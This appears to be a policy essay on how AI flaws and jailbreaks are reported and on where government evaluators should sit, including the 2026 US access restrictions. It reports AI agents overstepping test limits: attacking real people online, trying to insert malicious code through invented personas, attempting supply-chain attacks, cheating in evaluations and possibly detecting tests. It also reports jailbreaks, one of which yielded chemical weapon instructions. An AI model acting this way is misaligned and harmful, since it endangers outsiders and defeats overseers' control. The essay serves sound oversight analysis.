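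The site opened as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it so far delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. For the rest, the tester gets a list of recipients and a file to send herself. Even this could save her time, since they estimate that filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

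It is too early to know whether FLARE-AI gets more flaws fixed. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the designers changed the form in response to their complaints. But the designers haven't yet measured whether people report more often or developers respond faster. The tool also doesn't produce reports in the formats that regulators such as the EU AI Office require, so it can't replace the incident reports that companies must send them.

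### The American end of the route

CERT/CC is the most important recipient for flaws affecting several companies. FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to handle cases, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Staff at CERT/CC and the university's AI security response team review a report and, if they think it serious enough, arrange disclosure with the developers and with companies that build products on their models. This helps the tester in Nairobi, who may not know which companies those are.

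According to its *For Reporters*, CERT/CC also gives the flaw a CVE number if none of the affected companies can issue one, if a company that can declines, or if it isn't clear which of several companies should. The last case may be common for attacks that work on many models.

CISA used to handle its own cases in VINCE too. French (2026) reports in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* that on 17 September 2026 CISA launched a replacement, VINCE-NT, which it hosts and manages itself. Poireault (2026) adds in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* that CISA expected the new platform to work better with its internal tools. Active cases were due to move within weeks, while closed ones would stay in VINCE. People can still reach CERT/CC through VINCE, but a notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* said that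 all reports to CISA had to go through VINCE-NT after 17 November.

FLARE-AI's published link is to the old system. Unless its developers add a link to VINCE-NT, a tester who wants both CERT/CC and CISA to act may have to report the flaw twice, which is the duplication FLARE-AI should remove.

The move also means that CISA itself now stores reports of unfixed flaws, which a university used to store on its behalf. The US government could probably have obtained the reports before, but a foreign researcher who was comfortable sending one to a university might hesitate to upload it to a US government system.

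### Whom the designers consulted

Between June and August 2025, the FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine worked for AI developers, four for bodies that coordinate vulnerability reports, and three for bounty platforms. The 14 academics were all from American universities. The only organisations headquartered outside the United States seem to be the developer Cohere, in Toronto, and the OECD, in Paris, which together accounted for three of the 49 experts. The list of experts includes nobody from AISI, the EU AI Office, ENISA or a Chinese developer.

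Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they consulted mainly North American and European organisations and that future work should include other regions. Their choice makes some sense, because a reporting tool is of little use unless the companies that can fix the flaws accept its reports, and most of those companies are American. Nationality also hardly matters for much of the form, since a developer needs to know the model's version wherever the report comes from.

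It matters more when the question is whom people trust. The team asked the experts about the form's questions, wording, order and delivery, but not about where a receiving body should be. A Stanford researcher may see nothing odd about a list of recipients that includes CISA, while a researcher in Shanghai could get into trouble for using it. The consultation therefore can't show whether researchers around the world are happy with American hosts or object to them.

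The designers added a field for the reporter's country at the request of the developers, whose legal duties can depend on it, particularly under the EU's Digital Services Act. This suggests that a report can go to a body anywhere, as long as it includes the details that local law requires.

A common format and shared routing would therefore solve part of the problem wherever the receiving body is based. Clearinghouses in Pittsburgh, Athens and Nairobi could read the same file, and if one closed, testers could send their reports to another without learning a new form. The company would still need someone to read the reports and act on them.

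### When a tester reports a jailbreak

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, one that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of harmful request. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given detailed instructions for building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper got an automated reply and heard nothing more.

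In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from whatever vulnerability programmes they have. Google tells people to use the reporting tools inside its products, saying that such problems take long-term work to fix. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools, they found no way to describe a jailbreak's method and no guarantee of a response.

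OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes, open only to selected testers, that pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers must sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure, and OpenAI's terms state that "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA". Barton-Cooper and Gleave interpret these agreements as barring testers from warning a government, even after the jailbreak is fixed. They are less consistent about whether testers can tell other developers, saying first that the agreements prevent it and later that this is legally ambiguous. The later claim seems safer, but a tester without a lawyer would probably keep quiet either way.

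Moving a clearinghouse to another country wouldn't help with these agreements. A British tester who had signed one couldn't safely report the flaw to AISI or to an institute in Geneva. A government with authority over the developer could forbid such terms or require an exception for reports to public bodies. That is a reason to involve the developer's home country even if the clearinghouse is elsewhere.

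Anthropic has shown that a developer can manage with looser terms. Anyone can use its newer channel to report cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model without signing a confidentiality agreement, though the channel doesn't pay. Testers can tell other affected companies, and can publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, because Anthropic opened the channel after a reported cyber jailbreak led the US government to cut off access to the model. They may be right, but delaying publication also does less to make chemical and biological instructions safe, so reputation isn't the only reason for stricter terms there.

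Developers also rate the severity of the flaws reported to them, usually by criteria that outsiders can't see. They have a reason to rate flaws as minor, since a company would like to say that its safeguards held up in outside testing. Gleave has contacts at most of the big developers, but finds that they still dispute how serious a flaw is and set their own timetable for fixing it. Anthropic has published a common severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it wrote with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale should help, although developers would still be rating flaws in their own models.

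The essay is best read as a case report, since one unanswered email is weak evidence of how often companies ignore such reports. FAR.AI might also well get work from a system with more outside testing. The terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote are fairly solid evidence, but their suggestion that companies ignore reports for fear of creating evidence for future lawsuits is more speculative.

### A clearinghouse with no address

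Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to loosen their confidentiality terms, publish their grading criteria, keep reporting channels open all year and routinely share data on jailbreaks with each other. In the medium term, they propose an independent clearinghouse with four functions:

- accept reports all year from people whose identity it has checked
- grade them by one set of criteria, written with input from all the leading developers
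- notify every affected developer and the "relevant government entities" at the same time, and give the developers a limited period to fix the flaw before anyone publishes
- afterwards, help the finders to publish, pay them from money that the developers provide, and release statistics on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long repairs take

They don't say which country should host it. They take CERT/CC as their model and describe FLARE-AI as a first step, which naturally suggests an American clearinghouse, but they don't argue for one.

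Grading could happen almost anywhere if the host country has experts who can judge, for example, whether a set of biological instructions would work. The choice of host matters more for accepting and paying for reports. An American clearinghouse would have to follow American sanctions, so it might be unable to pay a researcher in Iran.

The choice of host would probably matter most for notification, because somebody has to decide which governments to notify. If the clearinghouse told only the US government, other countries would learn of a dangerous flaw late or not at all. If it told every government whose citizens use the model, dozens of agencies would hold details of an unfixed flaw, which is what security experts feared from the EU's reporting rules. A possible compromise is to tell most governments only that a serious flaw exists and when to expect a fix, and to share the details only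 with those that can help fix it.

### Flaws that nobody reports

Some researchers find flaws and tell nobody because they fear the legal consequences. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers with experience of legal risk in Britain or the United States, and eight professionals, including lawyers, who had supported researchers in legal trouble. The researchers discussed 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. The interviews took 54 hours in all, according to *Above the Parapets*, a summary on disclose.io's blog.

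Writing about the study in Lawfare, Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026), in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, ranked the sources of risk by how often participants mentioned them:

1. contract law, chiefly terms of service
2. the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act
3. the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act
4. defamation
5. the UK Computer Misuse Act
6. fraud, for example when a researcher opens accounts with false details

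Contract law was the top concern by a wide margin, which fits the Lisbon researcher's position. Moving the clearinghouse to a country with more lenient hacking laws would not reduce that concern.

The ranking doesn't show that British law is safer than American law, because two US statutes would rank above the British one if more participants had dealt with American law, whatever the statutes said. Pisaniello and colleagues warn that their data aren't quantitatively comparable. The participants were also partly self-selected, since Park's *Research on legal risk experiences* publicly invited people to come forward. The invitation asked for good and bad experiences, but people with a frightening story are probably more likely to answer. The study therefore can't be used to estimate what share of researchers face threats. Much of it also concerns ordinary software and social media platforms,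 not AI models.

The study is better evidence of what fear makes people do. Some participants abandoned projects or withheld their results. Others kept collections of vulnerabilities they were afraid to disclose. Three said they were offered life-changing sums for their collections and their silence, and one of them admitted considering the offer but reported turning it down.

Participants also said that American politics had made their work riskier. One described a university that closed whole research programmes and laid off researchers under political pressure. Politically motivated legal threats are growing mostly in social media research, so this is only indirect evidence about AI testing. But CERT/CC is part of a university and depends on federal money, so foreign governments could reasonably ask how well it would withstand similar pressure.

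Some researchers protect themselves by reporting through an intermediary, and Park and Thomas want governments to support this. The host country could matter here because a court there might order the intermediary to reveal a researcher's name. CERT/CC lets people use a pseudonym, though it gives their contact details to the companies concerned unless they ask it not to. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would check everyone's identity. This might keep out criminals, but it would also create a list of names, and researchers would need to trust the courts of the country that held it.

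## How government evaluators have performed at home and abroad

A report of a serious flaw is much more useful if somebody can test how bad it is. Three public bodies have existed long enough to be judged on such testing. Comparing them gives some idea of how much location matters, because the US centre is in the developers' home country, the EU AI Office serves a large foreign market, and AISI comes closest to a third-country host.

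They also differ a lot in money and staff. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* puts AISI's public funding at £100 million and its technical staff at more than 100. The British government announced that sum when it set up AISI's predecessor in 2023, so it isn't a yearly budget like the $15 million that Sexton gives for the US centre. Spread over three years, it would still be more than twice as much per year. The AI Office has more than 125 staff, but testing models is only part of its job.

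| | US centre | AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and money | About $15 million a year | More than 100 technical staff; £100 million in public funding | More than 125 staff, including a safety unit |
| Route to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements, with up to 30 days' early access under the June 2026 order | Voluntary agreements | Whatever companies offer; its legal powers are surest for models already on the EU market |
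| What it publishes | Assessments of Chinese models, and little recently about American ones | Results on named models, methods, software and an account of its own worst failure | Mostly rules and guidance |
| How often | Had stopped publishing research by November 2026 | About 40 posts from February to October 2026 | No regular series of test results |
| Freedom to publish unwelcome results | Doubtful, since the White House helps to manage it | Good in practice, but it belongs to a ministry and needs the companies' goodwill | Untested |

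### Testing under a secret framework

The executive order of June 2026 left the details of its voluntary testing framework for later. At the end of that month, the law firm HSF Kramer noted that the procedures, standards and definitions were still unpublished. The White House finished the framework in August but kept these details secret. Several senators wrote to ask for information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release any.

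Some secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them, and a detailed list of what worried the testers might help an attacker. But neither reason justifies keeping the basic rules secret, such as which models the centre should test, who sees the results and what happens if a model does badly.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of the administration, points out that the government could in theory name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to models and leave out its Democratic counterpart. The think tank offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders can't rule it out. Similarly, when an American model comes out, a foreign government can't tell whether it passed a demanding test, a superficial one or none at all.

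The centre's testers seem capable. They found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and their work with Anthropic exposed weaknesses in its safeguards that the company then patched, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*.

It is less clear who is in charge of the centre's evaluators. Around April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the centre. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The same month, President Trump put his intelligence chief in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI (Duster, 2026,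 *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*).

This might make the centre more effective, since its warnings can now reach people with the power to act on them. It probably also makes awkward results harder to publish, because more political appointees can object.

### Whether the home evaluator judges rivals evenly

Most of the assessments of named models that the US centre has published since 2025 seem to cover Chinese models. In September 2025 NIST released the centre's comparison of three DeepSeek models with American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Testers also counted how often each model repeated what the centre considered misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

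Other people can check the jailbreak result because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. The count of party narratives may be accurate too, but an evaluator in Brazil would probably also have asked how the American models describe American foreign policy. If the centre is biased, I expect the bias to appear mainly in which tests it chooses and which results it publishes.

AISI, an evaluator outside the United States, offers a partial check on the US centre's fairness. In July 2026, AISI and the US centre jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability, according to AISI's publications list. A test that the US centre helped run can't establish whether the centre was fair, so AISI's separate work on Chinese models is more useful.

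That work produced the estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for technically minded beginners to problems for experts with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a cyber range, a simulated network on which an AI agent tries to carry out a whole attack by itself. The main range had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI generally ran each model on it ten times and averaged how far it got.

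| Chinese model | Short tasks | Main range | Cost of a full-length range run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with a closed model released 4 months earlier | Level with one released just under 7 months earlier | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with one released 5 months earlier | Below one released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

The two closed models in the comparison cost about $85 for a run of the same length.

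The headline estimate of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's model, which did worse on the long attack. AISI treats the cyber range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. The results cover only cyber abilities, and AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

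AISI thus agrees with the US centre that Chinese models trail on cyber tasks, which makes it less likely that the US finding reflects national loyalty. Readers in Beijing who might discount this agreement because Britain is an American ally could repeat much of the work themselves, since the models are public and the tests are inexpensive to run.

The imbalance in publication is harder to defend. In late 2024 the two governments' institutes published joint pre-release evaluations of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. If the US centre now publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models but mostly keeps those of American models private, foreign buyers will get a lopsided picture even if every number is right.

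AISI might have a milder version of the same problem. Several closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI appear by name in its publications list up to late October 2026, but none from Google, whose AI division is headquartered in London. AISI may well have tested Google's models privately, or included them in studies without naming them in the summary, so the omission is only a reason to look more closely.

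### What AISI found in the newest models

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. Its previous ranges contained deliberate weaknesses for the models to find. Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The results below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

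| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

The models had some advantages that a criminal using the public version wouldn't have. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave them a head start. All the runs used the same network. Twelve successes out of twelve show that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into Zero Energy under those conditions, but they are much weaker evidence that it could break into a well-defended bank.

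At the median price, all 12 runs together would cost about $2,000, which almost any government could afford. It is much harder to find people who know how to build and secure a realistic network and can spend five months doing it. Computing costs can also rise. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that AISI warned in July that cheap tests may understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A small country would probably do better to borrow AISI's range than to build its own.

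AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, but published the results about two weeks after the release. OpenAI could use the results in time, but a hospital deciding how to prepare for the model could not.

The Zero Energy report is not a very good test of AISI's independence, because OpenAI had already rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability and AISI's results supported that rating. A better test came on 28 September, when AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra tried unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Four days earlier, Politico had reported that the White House had asked companies to withhold new models from AISI, so AISI had strong reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

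It has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Both found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but they differed over why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have had better training, or they may have realised they were being tested. The first explanation is better news for a developer, so an evaluator that is free to reject it is useful.

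### When a test reached real people

AISI's worst failure happened in July 2026, when it was comparing two cyber ranges using seven models and 122 runs. It had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and in ten runs agents used that access to act against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

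Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong in this way, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures aren't estimates of how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and AISI had turned off the developers' cyber filters. Some prompts also contained mistakes that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But in other runs, agents overstepped even though they had everything they needed.

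AISI took an hour to contain the activity, but the first alert came on 28 July, three days after the agents had begun acting. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the tests, so the activity was eventually detected through the institute's general security monitoring. Later on the 28th, AISI cut off all access to the models it had been testing and briefed the NCSC, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

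AISI had some warning that this could happen. On 21 July, four days before the first of these actions, it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It admits it accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

It was fairly open about the failure. It published its account in early August, little more than a week after the discovery, and said it intended to have METR, the American non-profit evaluator, conduct an independent review. It also paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had made three changes and could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026):

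- Agents get internet access only when somebody has justified it, and with tighter limits on what they can reach.
- Monitoring follows each test live and can block actions that go beyond the task.
- Staff review the design beforehand, on the assumption that a capable model may try to overstep, and check that it can solve the task by the intended route.

These are sensible changes, though most of them would have been sensible before July too.

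### Where dangerous tests should run, and who answers for them

Foreigners have little reason to care which country an evaluator's computers are in if its agents stay off the internet. Once the agents can go online, part of the test takes place on the sites they use, and the people they contact have not agreed to take part. AISI's agents acted on GitHub, which belongs to an American company. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents left behind and notify the users they had dealt with, but only afterwards.

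Experts disagree about how much the evaluator is to blame. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Mitchell thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind such incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, stresses that agents from several developers keep choosing routes nobody authorised, even though preventing this is worth billions of dollars to the developers. Both points seem right. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) treated the model's failure to respect limits as a contributing cause, but wrote that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves. By that standard, the evaluator is responsible for containment, and the developer is responsible for explaining its model's behaviour.

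AISI belongs to a ministry, so British ministers have to answer to Parliament for it. This helps foreign software volunteers less, because they can't vote in Britain. If they wanted compensation, they would probably have to sue there, since states are usually immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts. An international body might be even harder to hold to account, because such bodies often have immunity in their host country as well. Whoever hosts dangerous tests should therefore probably agree in advance to notify and compensate people abroad.

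The host also needs emergency responders that the evaluator can call immediately. AISI could brief the NCSC the same day because both are part of the British government. A joint laboratory in Geneva could make a similar arrangement with the Swiss authorities, but it would have to decide in advance which other governments to call.

The pause kept AISI from running its riskiest cyber tests for about two months, which strengthens the case for more than one evaluator. But a second evaluator with the same practices might have had to stop too. OpenAI described a similar incident at the private company Irregular, where a configuration error let models reach the internet from tests that should have been isolated. AISI notes that its choices about internet access and safeguards were common practice in the field. The safety rules for such tests may need to be international even if national laboratories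 run them.

### The EU AI Office

In autumn 2025 the AI Office was still struggling to hire, and important leadership posts were empty. Rigid pay scales made it hard to attract people from industry, and recruitment took so many months that some candidates accepted other jobs. According to The Decoder, AISI can pay above the usual government rates, although Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it pays less than the private sector. It has still recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

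In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and published an assessment. When Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model, only Germany's confirmed that it was even talking to Anthropic about it. The Decoder argued that Europe lacked a partner with the technical skill to deal with the company on equal terms. That is probably part of the reason, but Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, blamed a legal gap affecting models not yet on the European market. More staff wouldn't have closed that gap.

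As of early December 2026, four months after its new powers took effect, the Office doesn't seem to have announced an evaluation or a fine under them. This is only weak evidence that it isn't using them. Regulators often get what they want by asking, since companies know they could insist, and their correspondence with companies is usually confidential. The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, which could partly solve the hiring problem. But outsiders can't yet judge the Office as an evaluator the way they can judge AISI.

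### What private evaluators add

Evaluators outside government have the advantage of being able to speak more freely. When Scientific American asked about the July incident, AISI declined to be interviewed and the British government didn't make its staff available. Hobbhahn, whose company studies whether models scheme against their users, was willing to discuss it and implicitly criticise the developers.

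Evaluators outside government, such as METR, can also examine the government's own work. AISI could have asked another part of the British state to review its incident, but a review by METR should be more convincing to foreigners. METR also specialises in measuring how long a task a model can complete by itself, based on the time a skilled person would need, which matters for more than national security.

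Private evaluators lack governments' secret knowledge of weapons, which AISI stressed in 2024 as an advantage of state testers. Some depend on developers for income as well as access. The incident at Irregular showed that private evaluators are not necessarily safer than state testers.

### How much location explains

AISI has published the most useful results of the three, although it is in a different country from the developers, has no legal power, and relies on agreements that the companies could end. The US centre is closer to the developers and the AI Office has legal power, so neither advantage has been decisive. AISI's money, freedom over pay and technical staff probably explain more of its record than its location does.

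Three institutions are too few to separate these causes properly, and they have different jobs. Changes within one institution are somewhat better evidence, because its location stays the same. The US centre helped to publish evaluations of American models in 2024 but had stopped publishing research by November 2026. AISI now publishes more than it once did. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, it had at one point evaluated 22 models without naming them and published only two detailed evaluations.

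Location still matters in one respect, because the host government controls the evaluator's leadership. The US government could bring the US centre's managers into the White House, but it couldn't do that to AISI's. A future British government could do much the same to AISI if it found the results inconvenient. AISI has probably found it easier to criticise American models because British ministers have less to lose when an American company looks bad. An unflattering report on a model from Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would be a harder test.

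## What happened when Washington restricted foreign access in 2026

Three times in 2026, foreign evaluators had to wait for the strongest American models or lost access they had expected. Each episode is a rough natural experiment because access changed while much else stayed the same. For example, AISI's testers were as skilled in late September as at the start of the month, but they could no longer count on seeing a model before its release. The experiments are rough because the models also changed, and companies and officials made most of the decisions in private.

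### Europe's five-month wait for Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group through Project Glasswing, whose members could use a preview version to repair their systems before anyone used a similar model against them. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that most members were American companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase. AISI also got the preview. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

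The European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times by 11 May but still had no access. OpenAI was already sharing its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the AI Office and with European governments and businesses, and had promised them briefings from its engineers.

Schaefer reports that Washington opposed any wider release of Mythos on security grounds, so Anthropic may not have felt free to agree. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested that Anthropic might also have wanted only the best outside testers, with as little bureaucracy and risk of leaks as possible. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with AISI, which had a proven record.

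Both explanations are probably partly right. AISI's access in April shows that Washington wasn't keeping Mythos from every foreign tester, and OpenAI's quicker response suggests that the developer's own choice mattered. But OpenAI may also have responded more quickly because GPT-5.5-Cyber worried American officials less than Mythos did.

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission to call for ENISA to be given access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. Anthropic offered access in early June and met ENISA on 11 June. On 12 June, the day of the Commerce Department's order, ENISA learned that it would not get access after all, according to National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access*.

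Around 10 September, ENISA was finally testing Mythos 5, the preview's successor, along with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had come out only a week earlier. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether political pressure led to the agreement with Anthropic. The Commission's new enforcement powers had taken effect on 2 August, so Anthropic may have preferred to agree before the Commission tried to use them.

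Export controls don't explain all of this five-month wait, because the order was in force for less than three weeks of it. About two months of the wait came before the order and more than two months came after. Washington may also have influenced those months, since Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government over access for international partners.

ENISA's access also had limits. By the time ENISA began testing Mythos 5, Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which safeguards were switched on in ENISA's copy. The safeguards matter because a tester who has only a heavily restricted version learns how well the restrictions work, but much less about what the model could do without them.

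### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only Glasswing partners could use it. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to suspend access to both for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

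Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would switch off both models for all customers. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality at short notice, so it couldn't cut off only foreign nationals.

The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly alerted senior officials.

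Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out two conflicting accounts of what happened next and how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. In his view, the jailbreak gave users something like "a cyber weapon", and the order was a last resort. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which revealed minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

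Anthropic later published some evidence for its side in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company tested whether other models could write the same demonstration, and all of them could, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. If that result holds, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used Kimi K2.7, which no American order can withdraw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government hasn't published an assessment that contradicts it.

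Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This makes the original order harder to understand, since the supposed weakness of the old safeguards was its justification.

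On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The announcement included no similar promises to AISI or ENISA. The home-country evaluator therefore ended the episode in a stronger position than before, although foreigners had lost access too.

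The episode also shows a risk in sending flaw reports to a government with power over the developer. Ideally, Amazon would have reported the flaw first to Anthropic, which could repair the model, and the two companies would have had a shared scale for judging the flaw's severity. When the report reached the White House, the government responded by cutting off users. A researcher who wants a flaw fixed quickly might welcome that power, but one who fears an overreaction might keep quiet. A clearinghouse in Geneva wouldn't have prevented this, because Amazon could still have called Washington.

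### Testers and employees who lost access

The order also interrupted testing inside the United States. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports, citing anonymous sources, that the NSA's red teams could no longer use Mythos, which they had accessed through Glasswing. These teams try to break into the agency's own networks to find weaknesses. The agency may have kept access to earlier versions under other arrangements. A broad American order can evidently cut off American evaluators too, although they are probably better placed than foreign ones to get an exception.

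ENISA lost its invitation to Glasswing altogether, even though the order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not the older Mythos Preview. The American companies Cisco and Dragos kept their access to the preview. Anthropic may have been more cautious than the order required, or the invitation may have covered only the new model. The company hasn't disclosed how it chose. In either case, a foreign evaluator can lose more than an order takes away, because a company under threat has little reason to test the order's limits for a foreigner.

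Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to the president told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The request covered the whole country, including hospitals and businesses, not just AISI, so a narrower one might have done better. Still, Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and few other governments could expect more favorable treatment.

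The effect of the controls on AISI itself is less clear, because there seems to be no public account of which tests, if any, it had to cancel during the 18 days they were in force. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so the order came too late to stop that work. By July it was using Mythos 5, as its own incident that month showed.

There is equally little evidence about the effect on foreign staff. Under the order, a Canadian engineer in San Francisco without permanent residence could no longer work with Anthropic's two newest models, even to repair the flaw that had prompted the order. Rozenshtein warned that such controls might exclude some of the researchers needed for the repair. The department seems to have recognised the problem, because its letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and those of the approved partners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department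 Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the exemption covered Mythos 5 but didn't mention Fable 5. Nobody has published how many employees had to stop work or whether the repair took longer without them.

The same rule on foreign staff would have applied to a Canadian at METR in Berkeley. Good testers are often foreign, and putting an institution in the United States doesn't protect its access if many of its testers are.

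### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export controls traditionally cover goods, software and technical information that cross a border. But Fable 5 stays on a company's servers, and only the user's questions and the model's answers cross the border. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that foreigners use the technology without possessing it.

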